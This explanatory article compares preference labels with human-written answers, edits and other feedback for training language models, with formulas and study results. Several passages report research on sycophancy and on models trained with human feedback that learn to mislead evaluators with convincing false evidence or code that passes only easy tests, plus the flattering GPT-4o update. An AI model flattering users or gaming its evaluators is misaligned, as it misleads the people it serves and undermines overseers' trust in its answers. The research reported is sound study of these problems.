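# How people write, correct and check language model answers, compared with preference labelling

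## What does a preference label tell a model, and what does it leave out?

A large language model learns from text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one), but that alone does not make it a good assistant. It may follow a question with more questions, because many web pages do. Developers therefore train it further on human feedback. People write answers or judge the model's own, and training adjusts the model to fit those answers and judgments.

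Most of that feedback has come as preference labels. Each label records a person's choice of the better of two answers to the same prompt. Researchers call this person an annotator, labeller, rater or evaluator, and "overseer" covers them all. Overseers can also write the answer themselves, correct its text, comment on its faults, mark its reasoning step by step, or check it against written rules and outside sources. Whether the extra effort is worthwhile depends on how much a model can already learn from the choice alone.

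### How choices become training

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described the method that became standard in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. The OpenAI team hired 40 contractors, who first wrote demonstrations, or answers for the model to imitate, for about 13,000 prompts. The team then trained GPT-3, OpenAI's model at the time, to make those answers more probable, a step called supervised fine-tuning.

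The fine-tuned model then produced several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the contractors ranked them. The team used the rankings to train a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, higher for answers the contractors would prefer. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the language model answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and training made high-scoring answers more probable. This stage used the reward model's imperfect predictions of the contractors' preferences instead of new human labels.

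The same general training process is still in use. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes training ChatGPT's models with supervised fine-tuning on ideal answers written by people or existing models, then reinforcement learning on a weighted mix of reward signals.

How does a pile of choices turn into scores? The usual bridge is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

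P(A beats B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here x is the prompt, A and B are the two answers, and r(x, A) is the score the reward model gives to answer A. The logistic function σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to every answer to a prompt leaves it unchanged. To fit the reward model, developers compute the probability that the formula gives to the overseer's choice in each label, then adjust the scores to minimise the sum of −log(probability) over all labels.

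Reinforcement learning then looks for a model with a high average score, minus a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Without the penalty, training could wander off into odd text that happens to score well. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give the exact solution of this problem in its idealized form (their β is the inverse of the one used here):

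π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

π(y | x) is the probability that the trained model answers prompt x with text y, and π₀(y | x) is the starting model's probability for the same text. The number β sets the strength of the penalty, and Z(x) makes the probabilities for one prompt add up to 1. Training reweights the answers the model could already give, with weights that grow exponentially with score.

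Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the separate reward model. Solve the equation above for the score and it becomes r(x, y) = β log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + β log Z(x). The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in the difference between two answers. Put what remains into the Bradley-Terry formula, and the loss for one label is:

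loss = −log σ( β log[π(w | x) / π₀(w | x)] − β log[π(l | x) / π₀(l | x)] )

Here w is the answer the overseer chose and l is the one the overseer rejected. When training starts, the model is identical to the starting model, so both ratios equal 1 and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. The loss falls as the model raises the probability of w by a larger factor than the probability of l. A larger β keeps the model closer to the starting model.

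### What one label records

For example, a user asks a model how much interest 2,000 earns at 5% compounded yearly for three years. The model correctly calculates 1.05 × 1.05 = 1.1025, but then adds 0.05 instead of multiplying by 1.05, gets 1.1525, and answers 305. The correct factor is 1.157625, which gives interest of 315.25. The model also says the interest is tax-free, which nothing in the question supports.

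Suppose the overseer compares this answer, A, with an answer B that gives only 315.25, and picks B. The record now holds the prompt, the two answers and the choice of B. It would be the same whether the overseer redid the sum or chose B without checking it, because they disliked the tax remark or just prefer short answers.

Suppose that B had used simple interest and answered 300. An overseer might reasonably pick A, because it is at least an attempt at compounding and its figure is closer. The label then counts in favour of all of A, including the tax claim. The DPO loss uses π(w | x), the probability of the entire winning text, and has no term for a single sentence. The label also records only that one answer beat another, and both may be wrong.

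A preference label that records a choice between two answers carries at most one bit of information, and it carries a full bit only when both choices were equally likely beforehand. If overseers would pick one answer nine times in ten, the label carries about 0.47 bits on average. A ranking of four answers yields six pairwise comparisons but carries at most 4.6 bits, because only 24 orders are possible.

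Reward models are trained on many labels. If unsupported tax claims appear in rejected answers more often than chance across thousands of pairs, a reward model can learn the pattern. It can also learn how strong a preference is from how often one kind of answer beats another. But this takes many comparisons to teach something the overseer may have known at the first one and could have written down in a sentence.

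### Why the method spread all the same

Preference labels are easy to collect. Someone who would struggle to write a clear explanation of compound interest can still say which of two explanations is clearer. Choosing also seems easier than scoring, where each overseer has to decide what a 7 means. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of feedback for text generation, reports that rankings tend to be easier to collect than numerical scores. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) make a more careful claim in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, that the field uses comparisons widely because it assumes they are easier for people.

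A demonstration is only as good as its writer can make it. With preference labels, the model writes the answers and the overseer chooses between them, so the limit is what the overseer can recognize as better. If one of the model's answers is better than anything the overseer could have written, and the overseer can see that, training can make the model produce more answers like it.

In an early study, Ouyang and colleagues found that contractors preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model (the name for models trained this way) to those of the original GPT-3, which had over 100 times as many parameters. They also preferred InstructGPT to the baseline trained on demonstrations alone in 73.4% of comparisons. That figure does not isolate the value of a label, since InstructGPT also had extra data and extra training, and success was itself measured by preference judgements.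 Contractors who had produced none of the training data liked the answers about as much as those who had, so the model had not merely learned the tastes of 40 people. It may still have learned tastes that people in general share, including bad ones.

### When the better-looking answer wins

One such taste is for agreement. In this literature, sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of the truth. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found it in all five 2023 assistants they tested. When a user doubted its answer, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

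To find out whether preference labels encouraged this, the team had GPT-4 describe 15,000 labelled pairs from a public Anthropic dataset using 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's stated views. A statistical model then used those features to predict the overseers' choices and got 71.3% right, about as well as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. However, no single feature changed the probability of an answer being chosen by more than six percentage points, and truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen.

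So the labels rewarded both truth and agreement, which can conflict. Sharma and colleagues wrote up 266 common misconceptions and had the reward model behind Claude 2 score different replies to a user who held them. It scored a persuasive, sycophantic reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. This comparison slightly favored the sycophantic replies, which were the best of 4,096 attempts, while the corrections gave no reasons. Corrections that gave reasons usually scored higher than the sycophantic reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowd-workers without internet access also mostly chose the truthful reply, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

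Shapira and colleagues work out when a taste of this kind gets worse in training. Let p be the share of the starting model's answers that agree with a user's false belief. Under light optimization, the change in that share is roughly

p(1 − p) × (average score of agreeing answers − average score of correcting answers) / β

Sycophancy grows if agreeing answers score higher on average than corrections, and shrinks if they score lower. A model that almost never agrees with the falsehood (p near zero) barely changes in either case. The team then measured this difference for public reward models, using 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each prompt. Agreement had the higher average on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, and correction had it on the rest. Picking the top-scoring answer from ever larger batches made sycophancy more common on the first group of prompts and less common on the second,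 as the formula predicts.

This made preference labels the standard explanation for sycophancy, but two recent studies suggest that they explain less of it than was thought. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models whose developers had released a copy after every stage of training. On three benchmarks, the copies that had gone through supervised fine-tuning but not yet been trained on preference labels already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy measured after the preference stage. That stage raised the score in only four of nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. The team points out that much of the fine-tuning data came from larger models that had themselves been through preference training, so the small models may have picked up sycophancy indirectly from that training.

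Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested more widely, using 741 saved copies from 30 lines of open models. They inserted a moral verdict into the conversation as if the assistant had given it, then measured how readily the model dropped it when a user pushed back. Most lines showed a tendency to give way before any fine-tuning on human feedback, and later training increased it in some and reduced it in others. The later stages did determine which questions a finished model gave way on. These were hard to predict from its base model but much easier to predict from the copy saved after the preference stage. Some of that difference must arise because the preference stage comes at or near the end of training, so that copy is already close to the finished model.

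Preference labels therefore seem to be one source of sycophancy among several, and often a minor one. But they have not removed it either, even though this is the stage where human judgement is supposed to correct the model. Sharma and colleagues noted in 2023 that a reward model that strongly penalized flattery should have trained it out.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the claim that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) teaches models to fool the people whose approval they are trained on. They recruited 35 experienced readers to judge answers to questions about long stories, with three minutes per question, and 10 students who knew Python to judge programs, with ten minutes per program and the option to run tests. Neither group knew whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

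Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points across the three set-ups. Correctness barely moved. The telling number is the false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that overseers accepted as right:

| Task and source of reward | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward model trained on judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, reward model trained on preference labels | 46.7% | 70.2% |
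| Programming, reward for passing the two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained models made up more convincing evidence for wrong answers and wrote tangled programs that passed the few tests an overseer was likely to run.

These numbers need a large caveat. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward models for the story questions never saw the story, so they could reward answers only for sounding right. The language model saw only the story's opening, which in some 86 to 88% of cases was too little to determine the answer. When they supplied the full text and used a newer model able to read it, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training and the gaming of the reward disappeared. They did not rerun the human study and fixed only one of the three set-ups, though it was the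 one that used preference labels.

So the study is poor evidence that ordinary preference training makes models deceptive. It is still a decent demonstration of the narrower point that if whoever judges the answers lacks the information needed to tell correct ones from incorrect ones, the model will learn to give answers that persuade them. Real overseers often lack that information.

The best-known case outside the laboratory, which had no such artificial handicap, is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025. GPT-4o was then the model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million users a week according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to make impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

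According to OpenAI, the update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. These clicks rate single answers, and they record as little about the reason as preference labels do. Each change had looked useful by itself, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before launch, a small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it, but some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's launch checks included no test for sycophancy. The company released the update based on the users' response, a decision it later called wrong.

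Shapira and colleagues conjecture that labels reward agreement most when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because that person may hold the belief the answer should correct. ChatGPT users who clicked thumbs up or thumbs down were judging answers to their own prompts. The conjecture is still untested, and OpenAI's account is not enough to settle it because it is an early assessment of several changes made at once.

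### What else an overseer can do

*Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback*, a survey from August 2026, sorts feedback by its form. Ordinal feedback ranks answers, cardinal feedback scores them, and linguistic feedback uses words, either to supply a better answer or to comment on the existing one. With any of these forms, the overseer may judge only the final result or each step toward it.

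| Feedback | What the overseer does | What record results | How it enters training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference label | Picks the better of two answers | "B beats A" | Reward model and reinforcement learning, or DPO |
| Rating | Scores one answer, overall or on several qualities | One or more numbers | A reward model learns to predict the numbers |
| Demonstration | Writes the answer | A complete target text | Supervised fine-tuning |
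| Edit | Changes the text of the model's answer | The old and new versions | Fine-tuning on the new version, or a pair in which new beats old |
| Critique | Says what is wrong or right, without rewriting | A written comment | A model revises the answer to suit, and developers fine-tune on the revision; or the comment helps train a reward model |
| Step label | Marks each step of the reasoning | One mark per step | A reward model learns to score steps (process supervision) |
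| Rule check | Applies written rules or a rubric (a list of criteria) | A verdict on each rule | Verdicts become rewards, or decide which answers to fine-tune on |
| Source check | Looks up the answer's claims | Claims marked as supported or not | Mostly through a better-informed label, rating or edit |

Some of these forms of feedback can be converted into others, mostly in one direction. An overseer who changes "add 0.05" to "multiply by 1.05" in the savings answer has also produced a preference label, since the new version is presumably better than the old one, but nobody can recover the edit from the label. The richer record may not make a better model. By the survey's measurement, binary labels already hold most of the information needed to recover which answer overseers prefer overall, and the rest is worth collecting only if the training can use it.

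## What does a model learn when people write the answers?

A demonstration is one of the fullest records an overseer can leave, and supervised fine-tuning uses every word of it. For the savings question, an overseer might write:

> Each year the balance grows by a factor of 1.05. Over three years that makes 1.05 × 1.05 × 1.05 = 1.157625, so 2,000 becomes 2,315.25. The interest is 315.25.

This gives the model the method as well as the figure. It does not mark the tax remark as a mistake, because the remark never appears.

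### One token at a time

Training goes through the demonstration from left to right. At each position the model receives the prompt and everything the overseer wrote up to that point, and gives a probability to every token that could come next. The loss depends only on the probability of the token the overseer actually wrote:

loss = −Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt, yₜ is the token at position t, and the sum runs over all positions. A token the model gave a probability of 90% adds 0.11 to the loss, one at 25% adds 1.39, and one at 1% adds 4.61. The same objective works for recorded actions, such as the web searches people did to train OpenAI's WebGPT.

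The loss formula does not measure meaning. Suppose each word or number is one token. After "so 2,000", the model gives 25% to "becomes", the word in the written answer, and 75% to "reaches". At the end, it gives 25% to the correct "315.25" and 75% to "305". "Reaches" would have been just as good as "becomes", while 305 is wrong. Both positions add 1.39 to the loss, and training lowers the probability of "reaches" as strongly as that of "305".

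Many of the tokens in an ordinary answer are a matter of wording, so a model can lower its loss considerably by matching the writer's phrasing and still get the sum wrong. Two early teams noticed that loss can be a poor guide to quality. Ouyang and colleagues made 16 passes through the data because human ratings kept improving, although the loss on held-out demonstrations got worse after the first pass. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, found no correlation between quality and perplexity, a measure based on the average loss per token, and chose the final version of their model by hand.

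### From 13,000 demonstrations to 1,000

The three datasets that Ouyang and colleagues used to train InstructGPT differed in who had written the prompts:

| Training stage | Prompts from contractors | Prompts from customers | What contractors added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 11,295 | 1,430 | A written answer |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 answers |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

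The written answers were mostly short. For the contractors' own prompts, half ran to 18 tokens or fewer.

Contractors evaluated the models by comparing how they answered prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. The model trained only on demonstrations did better than GPT-3, even when GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples, but worse than InstructGPT, which was also trained on comparisons between answers. At the largest model size, contractors preferred InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and to GPT-3 with examples in 71%.

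The team also fine-tuned GPT-3 on two public collections of language tasks, with about a million examples from each. The resulting models won 30% and 27% of comparisons against the model trained on 13,000 demonstrations. Most of the public tasks had easily checked answers, while customers mostly wanted open-ended writing. How closely the examples resemble users' requests seems to matter more than how many there are.

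Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, Meta's language model, on 1,000 examples and used no preference labels. They took 600 answers from the websites Stack Exchange and wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit creative writing forum and 50 from an existing set of tasks, and wrote the other 200 themselves in a uniform tone.

Crowd-workers then compared the result, LIMA, with other models on 300 prompts. They preferred GPT-4's answer in 57% of cases and judged LIMA's at least as good in the other 43%. Against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, that second figure was 65%. In tests on a smaller model, training on up to 16 times as many examples did not improve the answers, as graded by GPT-3.5. Filtering the examples for quality and style raised the grade by half a point on a six-point scale.

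This led the team to propose the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and ability in pretraining, the first stage of training, on raw text, and that fine-tuning then teaches it which style and format to use with people. The best evidence for the hypothesis may be a side experiment. LIMA's 1,000 training examples contained no conversations, and the model failed on 15 of 42 turns when the team tested it in conversation. After the team added 30 sample dialogues to the training data, it failed on 1 of 46.

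### What held up

Later evidence supports the claim about style fairly well. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reviews evidence that fine-tuning mostly changes the probabilities of stylistic tokens and leaves the underlying representation of meaning alone.

The hypothesis's claim about ability has not held up. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) fine-tuned one copy of a model on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 school mathematics problems. The second was far better at mathematics. When GPT-4o compared the two models' answers to the mathematics questions using LIMA's instructions for judges, it still preferred the LIMA-style answers, many of which were wrong. *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) summarises this work as showing that style stops improving after as few as 100 examples, while reasoning keeps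 improving with more.

That weakens LIMA's main result, which also came from asking judges which answer they preferred. A thousand demonstrations can make a model sound like a good assistant, and judges who go by how the answers sound will rate it highly.

*Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* proposes that, for problems with checkable answers, demonstrations need only teach the form of a solution, and reinforcement learning can then improve the reasoning. The experiments used a model with only a billion parameters, so this is still a hypothesis for larger ones.

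Part of the dispute was over the meaning of "superficial", which nobody had defined. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) defines it using the length of the shortest program that gets a given performance out of a model. By that measure, strong performance takes a much shorter program after post-training (all the training after pretraining). This fits LIMA's idea that fine-tuning exposes abilities the model already has, but it also shows that exposing them can take a lot of work.

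### Hiring better writers

A model trained on people's answers copies their errors along with their skill. If nine writers in ten compound the interest correctly and one adds 0.05, the loss is lowest when the model also makes that mistake in one answer out of ten. In preference training, by contrast, if overseers usually pick the correct answer, the wrong one gets a lower score and the model gives it less often.

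AI companies are spending heavily to find better writers. Bloomberg's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) describes how Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI and Turing, which supply training data and people to AI laboratories, recruit bankers, lawyers, engineers and doctors. Bloomberg reported that Mercor advertised contract work at $20 to $185 an hour, while Surge AI offered up to $1,000 an hour for the expertise of startup chief executives and venture capital partners. *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (Malone, 2026) reports that the recruiting was still going on a year later, at $100 an hour or more for specialists.

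The fullest account of the work is *You Could Be Next* (Josh Dzieza, 2026), a feature for The Verge and New York Magazine based on interviews with more than 30 workers. On one Mercor project, several hundred people made up questions that a user might ask, wrote an ideal answer to each, which the industry calls a "golden output", and listed the criteria that made it ideal. Each task took hours. Some workers also had to explain every step that led them to the answer, in the voice of a chatbot thinking to itself, to produce a human-written reasoning trace. Others had to find "stumpers", requests that the current model could not handle.

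Mercor told Dzieza that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. Its customers have included OpenAI and Anthropic, but workers usually do not know whose model they are training, and their contracts forbid them to describe the work. The reporting therefore reveals much more about what people write than about how it is used. A golden output could be a target for supervised fine-tuning, a reference for grading, or both. OpenAI did not say in its 2025 account of its process how many of its ideal answers people wrote.

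Data labelled "written by people" may not be entirely human-written. Data companies forbid workers to use AI because they sell human expertise. But one retail specialist told Dzieza that as the time allowed for a task fell from eight hours to three and a half, she started asking chatbots to help her write stumpers, and then asked another chatbot to make the text sound more human.

### Facts the model does not have

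An expert's correct answer can teach a model to make confident claims about things it hasn't learned. Suppose the overseer knows the tax rules in the user's country and adds a correct sentence about them to the savings answer. If the model has already learned those rules, it learns to mention them where they are useful. Otherwise, it may learn to include a confident sentence about tax in answers about savings.

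Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this worry in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact.) Before any fine-tuning, they asked Google's PaLM 2-S model factual questions, such as where a place is or who founded an organisation. They asked each question with ten different sets of worked examples, and for each set they recorded the model's most probable answer and 16 randomly sampled ones. They counted a fact as unknown if the model never gave the correct answer, which happened for 36% of the questions. They sorted the rest by how reliably the model got them right.

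The team then fine-tuned copies of the model on different mixtures of these facts, keeping the number of examples constant, and tested them on other questions. These are the results for copies trained on a single category:

| Model's answers before fine-tuning | Test accuracy, training stopped early | Test accuracy after 50 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable answer always correct | 40.5% | 40.0% |
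| Most probable answer sometimes correct | 43.6% | 43.2% |
| Only a random sample ever correct | 39.2% | 35.4% |
| Never correct | 37.5% | 25.8% |

The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, and they did little harm until it had learned them. After that they did a lot. In the last row, accuracy on test questions that the original model had always got right fell from 95.6% at the early stopping point to 55.8% after 50 passes. So the training had damaged the model's use of facts it already had. Across all the mixtures, a simple linear formula fitted the results well:

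accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (share of examples that are known and learned) − 8.3 × (share that are unknown and learned)

Gekhman and colleagues also found two remedies. Developers can stop training early, or they can remove the unknown facts from the data, which did not lower accuracy in these tests. Training on facts the model got right only some of the time gave the best results, so it is a mistake to keep only the facts it gets right most reliably.

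It is less clear how far this applies to ordinary demonstrations. The experiment used one model and answers of a few words, and it treated a wrong answer as a sign of hallucination. A real demonstration may run to several paragraphs and contain one unfamiliar fact. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) summarizes two findings from later work that suggest how the damage could spread. When a fine-tuned model cannot answer a question, it imitates the replies it was trained to give about unknown facts. It also becomes more likely to produce newly learned names, even in unrelated contexts. If the first finding is right, writers could help by answering "I don't know" to some questions the model cannot answer.

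However, writers usually cannot tell which facts a model has already learned. Someone hired to answer questions the model gets wrong is fairly likely to write down facts it has not learned, although a model can also fail because it lacks a skill. Preference labels carry less of this risk when the model generated both answers, because training then shifts probability between answers it could already produce. Gekhman and colleagues thought their result might extend to DPO when the answers contain new facts, but they did not test this.

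### Mistakes the writer never made

The savings demonstration shows what comes after 1.05 × 1.05, but not what to do after writing 1.1525, because the overseer never made that slip. During training the model continues from the overseer's text, but in use it continues from its own. One slip can take it into text unlike anything in the demonstrations, where another slip is more likely. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) traces this problem of compounding errors to research on imitation from 2011. As a rough illustration, if each token had a 1% chance of taking the model into unfamiliar text, only 13% of 200-token answers would avoid it.

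With preference labels, overseers judge text the model has produced, including its mistakes. Some evidence suggests that this matters. In a programming experiment in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), fine-tuning on a fixed set of successful answers worked significantly worse than training the model on its own fresh attempts, and the model lost more of its earlier abilities. A model had written those answers, so the weakness comes from training on fixed text, whoever writes it.

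*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* still uses demonstrations but changes their role in training. The model writes its own answer, and a copy of the model with a demonstration in its prompt supplies the training signal for that answer.

*Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (Shaikh, Lam and colleagues, 2024) introduces another method, DITTO, which turns a few demonstrations into many preference pairs. It starts with a short round of supervised fine-tuning on fewer than ten demonstrations. The model then writes several answers to each of the same prompts, and DITTO treats the person's answer as better than all of them. It trains the model on these pairs with the DPO loss, generates new answers with the updated model, and repeats. Most pairs rank a demonstration above one of the latest answers, some rank it above an older answer, and a tenth rank a newer model answer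 above an older one.

In the savings example, w in the DPO loss would be the overseer's answer, and l would be the model's own answer of 305 with its tax claim. Plain fine-tuning only makes the overseer's answer more probable. DITTO also makes the model's answer less probable relative to the overseer's, so it corrects something the model wrote.

The team tested this on writing style, with seven texts from each of 20 authors. GPT-4 judged which model's output sounded more like the author:

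| Test | Plain fine-tuning | DITTO |
|---|---|---|
| Emails and blog posts, win rate against other methods | 56.8% | 71.7% |
| News articles, win rate against other methods | 73.9% | 82.5% |
| Emails judged by the 16 people who wrote the demonstrations | 55.5% | 68.8% |

The last row matters most because people judged emails meant to sound like them, without knowing which method had produced each one. Renewing the model's answers was also important. DITTO's win rate on the emails and blog posts dropped from 70.1% to 57.3% when the team collected all the answers at the start.

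These are all tests of style, where it is safer to assume that the person's version is better than it would be in arithmetic. If the model answered 315.25 in different words from the person's, DITTO would count that as a losing answer, so it does not stop the model from confusing wording with fact and could make the confusion worse. It also does not help with unfamiliar facts. Shaikh and colleagues prove that the trained model can do better than its demonstrator, but only under conditions that are hard to check in practice.

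Participants in the email study could start from a GPT-4 draft, and they often changed nearly half of it. DITTO used only the finished emails, not the changes.

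## What does a model learn when people edit its answers?

The changes that DITTO left out hold information of their own. An overseer who edits starts from the model's text, so the record shows which words the overseer removed as well as which ones they wrote. Suppose the model answers the savings question like this:

> After two years the factor is 1.05 × 1.05 = 1.1025. For the third year, add 0.05 to get 1.1525. The interest is 305, and it is tax-free.

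The overseer changes it to:

> After two years the factor is 1.05 × 1.05 = 1.1025. After three years it is 1.1025 × 1.05 = 1.157625. The interest is 315.25.

As Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) point out in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, one edit gives three training signals that researchers usually study separately:

| Signal | What the savings edit gives | How it enters training |
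|---|---|---|
| Target | The prompt and the 25 words of the edited answer | Supervised fine-tuning makes those words more probable |
| Pair | The edited answer (w) beats the original (l) | DPO, or a reward model |
| Cost | 9 changes: four replacements, one insertion, four deletions | Reinforcement learning favours answers that need fewer changes |

The size of the edit here is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into the other, counting each number or symbol as a word. Dividing this distance by the 28 words of the original gives 0.32.

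Each signal leaves something out. The target is a demonstration, so it does not mark 305 as a mistake. The pair contains both texts but, like any preference label, does not mark which difference mattered. There are fewer differences to consider, though, because 20 of the 25 words in the edited answer come from the original. The cost counts changes without weighing their importance, so deleting the tax remark adds 4 and replacing 305 with the right figure adds 1.

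Meta used edits to extend preference labels when it trained Llama 3 in 2024. Annotators chose the better of two answers and could then edit it. Meta ranked the edited version above the chosen answer, and the chosen answer above the rejected one. This ranking gives three preference pairs instead of one, and the best answer is no longer limited to what the model wrote.

### Raising some words and lowering others

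Because the two texts overlap so much, a program can work out which words the overseer kept, deleted or added. Yao, Schloss and Selvaraj (2023), in *Improving Summarization with Human Edits*, built a training method on this, called SALT. In their example, an editor changes "patient takes one aspirin daily" to "patient doesn't want to take aspirin". The program lines up the two sentences and finds that "patient" and "aspirin" stayed, that "takes", "one" and "daily" went, and that "doesn't want to take" is new. Each word then adds to the loss:

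kept or added word: −log p

deleted word: −log(1 − p)

Here p is the probability the model gives to that word at that point. If the model gives "305" a probability of 75%, the deletion adds 1.39 to the loss. Once training has lowered the probability to 10%, the deletion adds only 0.11. The words "The interest is" stay in the answer, so training makes them more probable.

The team tested SALT on medical visit notes written by software from the company Abridge. Doctors and scribes corrected these notes as part of their ordinary work, without instructions from the researchers. The team trained a small model on 1,279 edited passages from seven doctors. The model had already learned the task from a much larger set of conversations.

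Compared with plain fine-tuning on the edited text, SALT raised word overlap with the editors' versions from 57.8 to 58.4, and overlap in medical terms from 61.0 to 62.1. Both gains are small, and the margins of error overlap. The SALT model repeated about 5% fewer of the words editors had deleted, but also produced about 7% fewer of the words they had added.

Training on edits also made the model worse at its original task. Overlap with the reference notes fell from 36.1 to 34.3 with plain fine-tuning and to 34.8 with SALT. Mixing in older examples and treating each human-written reference note as if it were an edit of the model's note brought that score back to 36.3. It also raised the score on the edited notes to 60.4, a bigger gain than SALT achieved alone.

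Yao and colleagues also compared SALT with DPO, using GPT-2, a model with only 117 million parameters. Word overlap was 0.394 with SALT, 0.381 with plain fine-tuning and 0.379 with the better of two DPO settings. They attribute DPO's lower score to its penalising the whole rejected text, although editors had changed only about 6% of it. The DPO formula partly supports this explanation. The opening that both texts share cancels out of the loss, but matching words after the first change do not cancel, because they follow different text. The team did not have the resources to test a large model, so it is unknown whether the ranking would hold for one.

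### Putting the lesson in the prompt

Developers can also leave the model's weights alone and use edits to write better instructions for it. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, proposed a framework for this called PRELUDE. They assume that a person's edits follow from preferences that a few words can describe, such as "bullet points" or "informal, no closing". Their algorithm, CIPHER, repeats four steps:

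1. For each new request, it finds the most similar past requests and the descriptions of preferences stored with them.
2. The language model merges these descriptions into one and writes an answer that follows it.
3. The user edits the answer.
4. If the edit is larger than a set threshold, the model writes a description that would explain it. Otherwise CIPHER keeps the description it has just used. It stores the result for next time.

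From the savings edit, a model might infer that the editor prefers answers that include only what was asked for. That could prevent future remarks about tax, but it would do little to improve the model's arithmetic, because multiplying correctly is not a matter of preference.

In the main experiment, GPT-4 played the user. It had a different hidden preference for each kind of document, such as bullet points for Wikipedia pages and questions and answers for film reviews. This is the total edit distance over 200 rounds:

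| Method | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One description inferred from all past edits | 57,915 | 26,852 |
| Similar past edits shown in the prompt | 38,560 | 32,405 |
| CIPHER | 32,974 | 10,058 |
| True preference given to the model | 6,573 | 1,851 |

A single description for all documents made the summaries worse than no learning, presumably because an instruction that suits a Wikipedia page can worsen the summary of a film review. CIPHER did much better but was still far from the last row. In the summary task, its description was closest to the right preference in 48% of rounds, compared with 20% for guessing. In a small follow-up, three people edited a mixed set of answers to fit a stated preference. The total edit distance averaged 211 for CIPHER and 98 for the model that knew the preference.

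One advantage of a written description over a change to the weights is that the user can read and correct the description.

### Imitate, compare or count

If developers do train the weights, they must choose among the three signals. For each signal, Misra and colleagues derived a guarantee that limits how far the trained model can fall short of an ideal model, which best balances low edit cost against staying close to the starting model. Finding this ideal model is the same problem as in ordinary reinforcement learning, with the negative of the edit cost as the score.

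Their main assumption concerns how people edit:

P(y → y′) / P(y′ → y) = π\*(y′ | x) / π\*(y | x)

Suppose the ideal model would answer 315.25 nine times as often as 305. The assumption is that a user who receives 305 is then nine times as likely to change it to 315.25 as a user who receives 315.25 is to change it to 305. Under this assumption, pairs made from edits follow the Bradley-Terry formula, which justifies using DPO on them even though the model wrote only one of the two answers.

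The team also assumes that a single edit turns any answer into the best possible one with a probability of at least γ, and that the ideal model is among those that training can reach. Fine-tuning on the edited answers then has this guarantee, slightly simplified:

shortfall ≤ ε + constant × (1 − γ) × D

D is the distance between the starting model and the ideal one. Collecting more edits makes ε smaller but doesn't change the second term. If users nearly always correct an answer fully, γ is close to 1 and the second term is close to zero. If they usually make one improvement and stop, the model learns to write partly improved answers, however many edits the developers collect.

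The guarantee for DPO has no such leftover term, because DPO needs only the direction of the improvement. Its weakness is coverage, since it needs more edits when the logged pairs provide little information about the answers the trained model may give.

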